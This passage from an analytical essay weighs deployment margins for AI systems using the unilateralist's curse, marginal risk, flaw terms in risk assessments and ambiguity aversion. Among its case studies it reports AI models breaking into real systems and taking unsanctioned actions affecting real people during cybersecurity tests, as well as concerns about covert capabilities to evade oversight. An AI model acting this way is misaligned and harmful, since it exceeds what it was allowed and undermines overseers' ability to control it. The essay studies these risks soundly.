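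A developer that has already shrunk its estimate still needs to correct for the other developers' decisions. If another developer is going to release the system anyway, this developer's decision changes little. Its decision matters most when all the others hold back, and their holding back is a reason to lower the estimate further. With the same prior and noise, an estimate of +20 shrinks to +10. If there is one other developer and its estimate was negative, the corrected value falls from +10 to about +1. If there are four others and all their estimates were negative, it falls to about −11.

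Sensible bidders at auctions make the same adjustment, offering what the item would be worth to them given that nobody else bid as much. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on LessWrong, is therefore right that sufficiently rational agents can avoid the curse. A correct expected value still needs no margin, but the developer has to calculate it for the case in which its decision determines whether the system is released. To do that, it must guess how many others could release the system, what they know and what rule they follow. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually manage this, and requiring a margin on the unadjusted estimate is a crude substitute for the calculation.

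The argument reverses when several bodies each have a veto. If five regulators all had to approve the system worth +20, and each applied the bare rule with the same noise, all five would approve it only 42% of the time. Each should then approve some systems that look slightly harmful. Adding a margin at every stage of approval would block beneficial systems even more often.

### Shared errors and shared evidence

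The 58% depends on the five developers making independent errors. If they all made the same error, they would all reach the same decision, and the chance of release would be 16%, as for one developer. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the chance would be about 41%. Developers who use similar technology and tests probably share many errors, so a margin based on the assumption of independent errors would be too large.

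Consulting each other also helps developers less when they tend to make the same errors. Averaging five independent estimates cuts the chance of releasing the bad system to 1%, but only to 10% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

Bostrom and colleagues still suggest sharing evidence first. If disagreement persists, they think people should act as the group decides, even if they privately disagree. The group could follow existing laws, take a vote, or let one member decide. Even an arbitrary choice of member, such as the tallest, would bring the risk back down to that of a single decision-maker. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where attendees agreed on guidelines for resuming.

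Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter AI developers from sharing information and testing systems jointly, even when doing so is clearly beneficial. Without such contact, a developer can't easily tell whether its rivals have rejected a system or just haven't finished it.

Deferring to the group also faces a historical objection. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support them. Much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most of the people with access to them presumably thought it wrong. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better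 than the failures. They add that past societies often discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse may have brought it closer to the right level. The second reply leaves room for a margin in AI because, as Felstead notes, commercial pressure pushes companies to build ever more powerful systems.

### The argument from competition

The unilateralist's curse starts from the fact that others could deploy and concludes that each developer should be more cautious. Another argument starts from the same fact and concludes the opposite:

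1. Rivals will deploy similar systems whatever this developer does.
2. The right comparison is therefore with a world that already contains their systems.
3. Compared with that world, this developer's system adds little harm.
4. If only careful developers keep a margin, careless ones will take the lead, which is worse for everyone.
5. So a careful developer should not keep a margin that its rivals don't keep.

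Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a version of this argument as a reason for its rewrite that year.

The first premise is often too strong. In the five-developer model, if one developer refuses the system worth −20, at least one of the other four may still release it. The chance of that is 50% when they require no margin and 9% when each requires a margin of 20. So whether rivals will "deploy anyway" depends partly on their own rules. Companies also sometimes hold back. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety measures could keep up.

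The second premise concerns the difference between absolute risk, the total, and marginal risk, the increase over some baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several baselines in use, including human performance, the models available in 2023, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. At least six of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to the competitor baseline.

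Net value already measures the difference that deploying a system makes, in benefits as well as harms. If a rival is about to offer a similar system, most users will get most of the benefits even if this one is not deployed.

How much harm a second system adds depends on the kind of harm. Suppose a rival has already released a copy of the example system, and each copy has an independent 0.8% chance of causing a catastrophe that can happen only once. The second copy raises the total chance by 0.79 percentage points, so the rival's release is almost no excuse for releasing the second. The overlap between the two systems' risks matters only when those risks are enormous. A commenter on *Marginal risk is BS*, a post attacking the idea of marginal risk, imagined three developers who are each 80% likely to build a superintelligence, with a 90% chance that the first one built kills everyone. With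 two developers, the chance that everyone dies is 86.4%, and the third adds only 2.88 percentage points.

If the risks are closely correlated, though, the second system may add very little risk. Perhaps the 0.8% mostly reflects doubt about whether the technology is safe at all. If the technology is unsafe, the rival's system would have caused the catastrophe anyway.

A second system adds no risk of deliberate misuse if criminals could do just as well with the first. Williams and colleagues think this is often not the case, because criminals may not know that the first system can help them, may find it hard to switch, or may get more from two systems together than from either alone. Accidents such as bad medical advice increase if the second system brings in more users. If each system has a 1% chance of escaping human control, deploying two could double the risk, or more than double it if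 they interact.

Competition can make an otherwise good deployment harmful on net. Suppose a rival already provides 90 of the example system's 100 units of benefit. Suppose also that half of the system's 80 units of expected harm comes from misuse that the rival's system makes possible anyway, and the other half from an independent risk of losing control. Deploying then adds 10 units of benefit and about 40 of expected harm, so its net value is about −30, down from +20 without the rival.

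The fourth premise is the most persuasive, because a careful developer's system may replace a dangerous one instead of adding to the total risk. Suppose a rival's system has a 2% chance of causing the 10,000-unit harm if everyone uses it, the example system has a 0.8% chance, and each system's risk is proportional to its number of users. If the example system takes half the rival's users, the total chance falls from 2% to 1.4%, which reduces expected harm by 60 units.

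But that is a benefit of deploying, so it belongs in the estimate and isn't a reason to lower the margin as well. The developer also has to be right that it is the careful one. Williams and colleagues note that companies know little about each other's safeguards and may be biased towards their own. The developer most convinced that its safeguards are better will be the first to use this excuse, which is another case of the unilateralist's curse.

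### If every developer reasons this way

Suppose five developers can each release the system worth −20. The first release brings 100 units of benefit and 120 of expected harm, so nobody should go first. Each later release adds 2 units of benefit and no further harm, because criminals can already use the first. A developer who is sure that someone else will release can therefore add 2 units of benefit by releasing too. If all five think this way, they all release, and the result is 108 units of benefit against 120 of expected harm. This is a net loss of 12 units, even though each developer correctly predicted that others would release.

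The error comes from counting releases that haven't happened yet. If developers counted only systems already on the market, they would still value the first release at −20, and nobody would make it. But a careful developer would then have to wait for a rival to release first, and so may lose its lead.

The law already rejects some excuses of this kind. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who was employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the same cancer. Each mine's operator could truthfully argue that taking precautions at that mine alone would have made no difference. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all five operators liable.

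Even when the baseline is existing systems, a cap on added risk can let total risk rise gradually. *Marginal risk is BS* notes that if ten companies each add 1% in a month, the total rises by 10%, and that a company can stay under any cap by taking smaller steps. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that each model may look safe while the total becomes unacceptable, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use. A rule that weighs benefits against risks is less vulnerable, because if every step adds more benefit than harm, so do all the steps together. But the estimates have to be right each time, and comparing the total with its level in a fixed year, such as 2023, would help reveal errors.

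Competition is a much better argument against voluntary margins than against binding ones. In the original model, the chance that someone releases the system worth −20 falls as more of the five developers adopt a margin of 20:

| Developers with a margin | Chance of release |
|---|---|
| 0 | 58% |
| 1 | 51% |
| 2 | 43% |
| 3 | 34% |
| 4 | 23% |
| 5 | 11% |

The first developer to adopt the margin cuts the risk by about 7 points and puts itself at a disadvantage against all four rivals. The last to adopt it cuts the risk by about 12 points and is at no disadvantage. A binding margin moves all five developers to the bottom row at once. It also makes the first premise mostly false, since rivals are also barred from deploying systems that fail the margin.

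Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, accept that the competition problem is real, and argue that by its own logic Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since moved in that direction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes principles for legislation alongside the company's voluntary steps.

However, a law binds only the developers within its jurisdiction. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if everyone defers to national laws, the country with the most favorable view of a project will be the most likely to allow it. A government considering a margin requirement then faces the same argument from competition that its companies faced, and has to judge how many foreign developers could release the system and whether their governments would agree to a similar rule.

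## The chance that the risk assessment itself is wrong

The corrections for selection and for rival developers both assume that people know roughly how large the errors in their estimates tend to be. Often they don't, because the whole analysis may rest on a mistake. The testers of the example system could have overlooked the main way it causes harm, and then their 0.8% would not account for it, however carefully they calculated it. Model uncertainty is this doubt about whether the analysis itself is sound.

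### What a reported probability leaves out

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates the chance of a disaster really gives the chance of disaster if the expert's argument is sound. To get the overall chance, we have to add the case where it isn't:

P(harm) = P(harm if sound) × P(sound) + P(harm if flawed) × P(flawed)

The flaw term is the chance that the argument is flawed multiplied by the chance of a catastrophe if it is. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks very solid, so we give it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and we think the chance of a catastrophe if it is flawed is also only one in a thousand. The flaw term is then one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. If the catastrophe did happen, the most likely explanation by far would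 be that the report was wrong.

According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that destroys the Earth. Nobody can be nearly so sure that an argument contains no mistake.

A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than reported. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but reply that when the reported risk is tiny, practically any other value is higher. By the same reasoning, someone who is 99% sure that a system will cause a catastrophe should lower that estimate to allow for having made a mistake. The possibility of a flaw should raise the example system's 0.8% estimate only if there is some reason to think that flawed assessments understate risk more often than they overstate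 it.

Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid every action that nobody can prove safe, because without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping a pencil seems just as likely to end the world as dropping it, so the two risks cancel. AI is in any case a poor example of a far-fetched risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on how the public should assess risks, observes that the probabilities of disaster people claim for AI are very far from tiny.

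### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence on how often scientific arguments contain serious errors. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 of the papers in a large biomedical database, mostly for honest mistakes. One statistical model estimated that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones. Ord and colleagues treat the retraction rate as a lower bound on the rate of serious errors, since a paper can be badly wrong without anyone retracting it.

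People get simple arithmetic wrong surprisingly often. Hospital staff give the wrong dose about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on it. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in roughly 11% of statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. Audits of working spreadsheets found errors in around 88% of them.

Sometimes the arithmetic is correct but the model leaves something out. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 because they had neglected the contribution of lithium-7. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The theory behind the model may also be incomplete, as when Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years without knowing about radioactivity.

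The closest case to an AI risk assessment is the safety report for an American particle accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. One fear was that it might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole planet into more strange matter. Physicists put the chance of this below two in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, which is far larger than the reported risk.

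The safety case had a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but nobody would be around to do the calculation on a planet that hadn't survived. Tegmark and Bostrom noticed this only after the accelerator had been running for five years. They corrected for it and put the risk below one in a trillion per year, which is lower than the original bound. A flawed argument can still reach the right conclusion, so the chance that a safety case is flawed is not the same as the chance of disaster.

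None of these rates applies directly to AI. They range from under 0.1% to 88%, largely because they count different things, from rounding errors to withdrawn papers.

### The example system with a flaw term

Suppose that if the example system's assessment is flawed, the chance of the 10,000-unit harm is 3% instead of 0.8%. Net value reaches zero when the overall chance of harm is 1%. Writing q for the chance of a flaw:

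0.8% × (1 − q) + 3% × q = 1%

This gives q = 0.2/2.2, or about 9%. If there's more than about one chance in eleven that the assessment is flawed, the developer shouldn't deploy. The answer depends heavily on how bad things are in the flawed case:

| Chance of harm if the assessment is flawed | Chance of a flaw at which net value reaches zero |
|---|---|
| 2% | 17% |
| 3% | 9% |
| 10% | 2% |
| 50% | 0.4% |

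Estimates of how common flaws are and how serious they are have to use the same definition of "flaw". If it means any significant weakness in the reasoning, flaws are common, but most will leave the chance of harm close to 0.8%. If it means that the testers missed the main danger, flaws are much rarer and much worse. Combining the frequency from the first definition with the severity from the second would make almost any system look too dangerous to deploy.

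### How AI risk assessments have fared

In regular published reports, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophe from its models in words such as "very low" and "low", not as probabilities. Its second *Risk Report* (August 2026) partly corrected its first *Risk Report* (February 2026).

The correction concerned chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters didn't run on the platforms where outside contractors rate the models' answers. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so anyone reviewing flagged conversations would have seen nothing wrong. About 50,000 people had access.

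Anthropic then had a model search the conversations. It marked 1,197 as high risk, nearly all of them from the company's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the other 62, along with a sample of the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk. But the February report hadn't considered these platforms, and Anthropic changed its February verdict from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document, places this change in the category of known weapons rather than novel ones. Anthropic said it was worried about an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", which amounts to raising the flaw term because of one flaw that apparently did no damage.

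The August report also raised the rating for misalignment, meaning harm from models that act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low" because of a series of incidents in cybersecurity tests. In April, Anthropic had rated the risk from its Mythos Preview model "very low" but higher than for earlier models. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low" in August, but raised it to reflect uncertainty. Senior people at the company disagreed about whether to raise it.

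This is about as close as a company has come to applying the formula in public. Anthropic estimated the risk assuming its argument was sound, then raised the estimate because the argument might be wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the document in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agreed with the increase. He thought model uncertainty was enough to justify "low" even for someone who accepted nearly all the claims, and he leaned towards "medium" himself.

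He also pointed out a structural weakness in the argument, which rests on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to get around oversight without leaving traces. Anthropic acknowledges that if this is false, many of its other claims fail too. When many claims depend on one premise, a long list of them gives much less protection than it seems to. The physicists who assessed the black-hole risk at the Large Hadron Collider did better. They argued that black holes would decay, that any that didn't would be unable to shed their electric charge, and that the survival of dense stars rules out fast-growing ones. Each argument was meant to hold even if the one before it failed.

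Anthropic's first search for incidents missed one. The search covered about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which the company's models had broken into real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case. Staff came across the set in August while collecting material for an outside evaluator. A later search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

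More evidence arrived after the August rating. In nine of 43 test runs by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute reported this ten days before the August report came out, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared only in October.

### METR's reviews

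The outside evaluator was METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do. In May 2026 it published a review of a different part of the February report, in which Anthropic rated the risk of a model causing a catastrophe by automating research as "very low", based mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the lowest available answer to the crucial question, whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, was "<50% chance". All 16 employees could have chosen that answer whether they thought the chance was 1% or 40%.

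Five of the 16 had first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them, and four changed their answers or explained that they had meant something else. The fifth never answered directly. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but noted that following up on only the worrying answers could bias the result. It also objected that AI could speed up research dangerously without automating all of it.

METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support its "very low" rating, and that it would probably have disagreed with the rating based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed with the rating anyway because its own tests and months of public use had turned up no sign that the model could do such research. Like the strange-matter report, this one gave a poor argument for an apparently correct conclusion.

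By August the same question had become harder to answer. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it was less confident than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. Anthropic now rated the risk "low". METR had much more access to internal data for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress due to automation.

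Within six months, Anthropic had revised one of the February report's main verdicts and outsiders had found the argument for another inadequate. It would be hard to defend a flaw term that gave the next such report only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a significant flaw, and even 9% looks low for flaws of this broad kind.

The cases provide much less evidence about how dangerous the flaws are. No catastrophe followed, but that was the likely outcome whether the risk was 0.1% or 1%. The verbal ratings don't show how much the risk changed either. If moving from "very low" to "low" meant that the risk was 1.1 times as high, the same correction would raise the example system's risk from 0.8% to 0.88% and leave the system worth +12. If it meant twice as high, the system would be worth −60. The cases also all come from one company that looked for its mistakes and published them. A developer that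 has never corrected a risk report may have made fewer mistakes, or it may not have looked for them.

### Counting the same doubt twice

Suppose the example system's developer allows for a 5% chance that its assessment is flawed, and a 3% chance of harm in that case. The overall chance of harm rises to 0.91%, and net value falls from +20 to +9. A regulator then requires a margin of 20 units because risk assessments are often wrong. The system fails this requirement, even though its net value of +9 already accounts for the chance that the assessment is wrong.

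The main objection to basing a margin on model uncertainty is that it counts the same doubt twice, and as arithmetic the objection is correct. The formula with the flaw term is a proper expected-value calculation, so it already includes the chance that the assessment is wrong. Once someone has done that calculation, the rule without a margin gives the right answer. A regulator who took Anthropic's August rating of "low" and added a margin because of the cybersecurity incidents would be counting them twice, since Anthropic had already raised the rating because of them.

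Nor does it help to reply that the 5% is itself uncertain. If the chance of a flaw is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, the average is 5% and the system is still worth +9. (This assumes that the harm in the flawed case is the same either way. Some people also think that not knowing the probabilities calls for extra caution in itself, which is a separate argument.)

Defenders of a margin have a better reply. Nobody can be relied on to do the calculation properly, because assessors can't list errors they don't know about. In February, Anthropic couldn't have allowed for the missing filters on its contractor platforms, because it hadn't thought of those platforms as a source of risk. Ord and colleagues make the general point that an argument can allow for mistakes in its parts, but that fully allowing for the possibility that the argument itself is flawed takes a further argument from outside it.

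An assessor can estimate the chance of error without identifying the errors, just as an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down without knowing which ones. The assessor could look up how often similar assessments have failed and use that rate, however rough. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that imprecise, contested probabilities are unavoidable whenever doing nothing is also a choice. So unknown errors make the correction hard to estimate, but they don't show that a margin should replace it.

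The stronger part of the reply is that a regulator can't check the correction. Suppose the developer claims a 5% chance of a flaw. The example system is worth +9 at that figure, but about −6 if the true chance is 12%, so the developer has an incentive to claim 5%. The developer's past record would be weak evidence for either figure. If the regulator examined 20 of its earlier assessments and found one serious flaw, that would favour 5% over 12% by less than two to one, and no developer has 20 comparable assessments of systems this powerful.

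Outsiders have trouble establishing basic facts. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that Anthropic hadn't fully answered whether the three break-ins it had disclosed were the only ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Such a review can catch bad reasoning but is unlikely to catch a filter that is switched off without the company's knowledge.

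### A margin in place of the correction

The regulator can get round the problem by asking for the uncorrected estimate, the one that assumes the analysis is sound, and adding a standard allowance of its own. The allowance is then a margin, and it takes the place of the developer's correction instead of coming on top of it. Its size follows from the formula:

required difference = P(flawed) × (expected harm if flawed − reported expected harm)

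The risk assessment has a 5% chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the chance of the 10,000-unit harm is 3%, so the expected harm is 300 units. The table gives the margin for three reports, each on a system that could cause this harm.

| Reported chance of harm | Reported expected harm | Expected harm with the flaw term | Required difference | Equivalent ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 80 | 91 | 11 | 1.1 |
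| 0.08% | 8 | 22.6 | 14.6 | 2.8 |
| One in a million | 0.01 | 15 | 15 | About 1,500 |

The required difference barely changes from row to row, while the ratio goes from 1.1 to 1,500. Model uncertainty is therefore a good reason to require a minimum difference, but not a minimum ratio. On this argument, Saunders's factor of ten would be far too strict for the example system. It would also be far too lenient for a system that merely looks very safe, such as one with benefits of only 1 unit and a reported one-in-a-million chance of harm. That system's reported ratio is 100, so it easily passes, but its net value is −14 once the flaw term is included. Nobody can meet Saunders's condition of ruling out tenfold errors when the reported risk is one in a million.

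The required margin depends on the size of the worst possible harm. A customer-service chatbot that could do at most 100 units of damage would need a margin a hundredth as large, even if its risk assessment were just as likely to be wrong.

The reply fails if developers correct their estimates anyway. A developer that privately includes a flaw term reports 0.91%, and the regulator's 11-unit margin then blocks a system worth +9. The rule has to specify which estimate developers should submit, and a developer may find it odd to submit a number that it believes is too low. A similar problem arises if the regulator has already shrunk the estimate using a prior that allows for badly failed analyses, because adding the standard margin would count some of those failures twice.

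It also fails if the standard allowance is less accurate than the estimate it replaces. An evaluator with full access to a company's data and staff may be able to judge that a particular assessment has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, or a 30% chance. Using 5% for both would ignore that knowledge. And if the assessors deliberately made pessimistic assumptions throughout, a flaw may be as likely to have exaggerated the risk as to have hidden it, in which case the chance of a flaw doesn't justify a margin.

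A second assessment, where possible, can help more than either the margin or the correction. If two teams independently estimate 0.8% and each has a 5% chance of a flaw, both are wrong only 0.25% of the time, and the example system's net value rises from +9 to more than +19. But if they work from the same documents and would both miss the same danger 4% of the time, it rises only to about +11.

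## Aversion to risk and to ambiguity

Suppose the developer of the example system has allowed for selection, rivals and possible flaws in the analysis, and still estimates a net value of +20. Deploying would carry a 0.8% chance of ending up 9,900 units worse off. People often turn down gambles that are favourable on average, which economists call risk aversion. For example, few would stake their house on a 51% chance of winning a second one. Ambiguity aversion means avoiding a gamble because its odds are unknown.

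### Diminishing marginal utility

The usual explanation of risk aversion is diminishing marginal utility. Utility measures how good an outcome is for someone, and each extra dollar tends to add less of it than the last. A second house would improve your life less than losing your only house would damage it, so a 51% chance of winning a second house isn't good enough to justify betting the one you have.

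This matters for AI because much of the promised benefit is extra wealth, while the worst harm is the loss of lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) calculated how much extinction risk would be worth taking for faster economic growth. In his simplest model, society chooses how many years, T, to run a powerful AI. While it runs, consumption grows at a rate g and there is a chance δ per year that it kills everyone. Consumption ends up e^(gT) times as high as today, and the probability of survival is e^(−δT). For simplicity, the model assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that survivors keep the final level of consumption forever.

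An extra year of AI adds g to consumption but risks everyone's life with probability δ. Society should therefore keep going until

value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = g/δ

Jones takes a year of life in the United States to be worth about $250,000 and a year's consumption to be about $40,000, so the left-hand side starts at about 6. If the AI brings 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, the right-hand side is 10, and society should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. If the annual risk is 2%, the right-hand side is 5, and society should never start. (Jones says that these risk figures are made up.)

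How long it takes to get from 6 to 10 depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If today's consumption is 1, the utility of consuming c is:

- 6 + ln c, if γ = 1
- 7 − 1/c, if γ = 2
- 6.5 − 1/(2c²), if γ = 3

With γ = 1, utility has no upper limit, and consumption has to grow 55-fold before a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. That growth takes 40 years and brings a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, utility cannot exceed 7 and is already 6, so a 57% rise in consumption is enough, which takes 4.5 years and brings a 4% risk of extinction. With γ = 3, the risk is 2%.

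This model overstates the case for AI by assuming that growth stops when the AI stops running. *'The AI Dilemma'*, a forum post that summarises and extends Jones's work, allows for 2% growth without AI. With γ close to 1, this shortens the best running time from 37 years to 15, which cuts the total risk from about 31% to 14%.

### How much risk growth can justify

Jones's second model is closer to a decision about deployment. Society either adopts the AI permanently, facing a single immediate risk of extinction, or never adopts it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

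| Curvature | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

The row for γ = 2 is easy to check. After discounting, the future without AI is worth 325 years of today's consumption for each person now alive. Growth of 10% raises this to 342, and infinite consumption raises it to only 350. Since 325 is 7.1% less than 350, a risk above 7.1% isn't worth taking even for infinite wealth.

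If AI also halves the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 years to 200, the future with 10% growth is worth 458. As Jones puts it, longer lives are "in the same units" as extinction risk, so they don't run into diminishing marginal utility. Caring more about future generations strengthens the effect. With infinite consumption and γ = 3, lowering the discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 2.6% to 0.9% if AI doesn't affect mortality, but raises it from 26.9% to 91% if AI halves the death rate. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* similarly finds that, for people now alive, high chances of catastrophe are often worth accepting even with diminishing returns to extra years of life.

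Other assumptions give much lower figures. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) considers an AI that raises growth to 30% a year. With a discount rate of 3%, it finds an acceptable risk of 45% for γ = 1, 0.28% for γ = 1.5 and about 0.001% for γ = 2. (The text gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but the table gives 0.28%.) Much of the difference from Jones comes from how the paper values life. Its results imply that a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption when γ = 1.5 and about 47,000 when γ = 2. Jones sets this value at 6 in every case. That fits what people pay to avoid small risks of death, so his figures are more believable.

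Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. He recognises that many would disagree, and anyone who thinks the chance of extinction is worse should accept less risk than his table allows.

### What risk aversion adds to the example system

Jones recommends adopting AI whenever that raises expected utility, without requiring a margin, so all the caution comes from how he values wealth and lives. A margin for risk aversion therefore makes sense only if the benefits or harms are added up in money. If each unit is a year of healthy life, the +20 needs no correction for the diminishing marginal value of money.

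When the benefits are in money, the correction can be large. With γ = 2, a system that multiplies everyone's consumption by k adds k − 1 years of today's consumption each year, but this is worth only (k − 1)/k of a year's consumption, so the monetary figure is too high by a factor of k. A regulator who counts benefits in money and values lives correctly would need to require a ratio of 2 for a system that doubles world consumption, 10 for one that multiplies it by ten, and 1.001 for one that raises it by 0.1%.

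Large monetary harms also need correcting. If the example system's 10,000-unit harm is a loss of half the world's consumption for a year, then with γ = 2 it counts for about twice its monetary value, and the net value falls from +20 to −58. If the harm is instead 1% of the world's consumption, spread evenly, the net value falls only to +19. This is why governments usually ignore risk aversion for ordinary projects whose costs they can spread over many people.

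Someone who accepts all these corrections might still want to give catastrophes extra weight. The example system fails if the harm counts for more than 1.25 times its estimated size. But if a catastrophe really is 1.25 times as bad as estimated, the estimate should be raised to 12,500 units, and the bare rule then gives the right answer.

### Ellsberg's urn

So far the chance of harm has been a known 0.8%. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a gamble in which some of the odds are unknown. An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. One ball is drawn at random, and you win a prize if your bet on its colour is correct. Would you rather bet on red or on blue? And would you rather bet that the ball is *not* red or that it is *not* blue?

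Many people choose "red" and "not red" because they know the odds of both. No single set of probabilities can justify both choices, because preferring "red" to "blue" implies that red is more likely than blue, while preferring "not red" to "not blue" implies that red is less likely.

The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, one of the axioms from which Leonard Savage derived expected utility in 1954. Under this principle, if two bets give the same result in some case, that case shouldn't affect which one you prefer. If the ball is yellow, both bets in the first pair lose and both bets in the second pair win, so the yellow balls shouldn't affect either choice. If the ball isn't yellow, "not red" wins exactly when "blue" does, and "not blue" wins exactly when "red" does. Someone who prefers "red" to "blue" should therefore prefer "not blue" to "not red".

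Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) describe ambiguity aversion as "ubiquitous in the real-world". Experiments have mostly confirmed it when people stand to gain, but some studies have found that most people prefer the ambiguous option when they stand to lose. Since AI catastrophes are losses, an argument for requiring a margin against them may fail if it rests only on how common ambiguity aversion is.

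### Deciding with a range of probabilities

Several decision rules fit Ellsberg's choices. Suppose experts agree only that the example system's chance of harm lies between 0.4% and 1.2%. The expected harm is then between 40 and 120 units, and the net value is between +60 and −20, with the midpoint still at +20.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed the maxmin rule in 1989. Under this rule, you find each option's lowest expected utility across all the probabilities in the set, then choose the option for which it is highest. In the urn, "red" wins with a probability of one third, while "blue" might have no chance at all. "Not red" wins with a probability of two thirds, while "not blue" might win only a third of the time. The rule therefore leads to both of Ellsberg's choices. For the example system, the lowest net value is −20, at the 1.2% probability, so under the rule the developer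 should not deploy. To pass, the system would need benefits of 120 units, one and a half times the midpoint harm.

A less pessimistic version, which economists call the Hurwicz rule, gives a weight α to the worst case and 1 − α to the best. The example system is then worth

60 × (1 − α) − 20 × α = 60 − 80α

This is negative only if α is more than three quarters. With equal weights, the rule gives the midpoint, +20, and needs no margin.

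The smooth model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, covers every possible chance of harm, not only the extremes, and assigns a probability to each. The developer works out the net value x for each possible chance of harm, applies a function that makes bad values count for more, and averages the results using these probabilities. One such function is −e^(−ax), where a higher a means more aversion to ambiguity.

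Suppose that 0.4% and 1.2% are equally likely. If a is 0.02, an extra unit in the bad scenario counts about 5 times as much as one in the good scenario, and deploying the system is as good as a certain gain of 5 units. If a is 0.04, it counts about 25 times as much, and deploying is as bad as a certain loss of 4 units. The developer should refuse to deploy if an extra unit in the bad scenario counts more than about 11 times as much as one in the good scenario.

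| Rule | Value of the example system | Benefits needed | Ratio to midpoint harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value at the midpoint | +20 | 80 | 1.0 |
| 60% weight on the worst case | +12 | 88 | 1.1 |
| Smooth model, a = 0.02 | +5 | 95 | 1.2 |
| 80% weight on the worst case | −4 | 104 | 1.3 |
| Smooth model, a = 0.04 | −4 | 104 | 1.3 |
| Maxmin | −20 | 120 | 1.5 |

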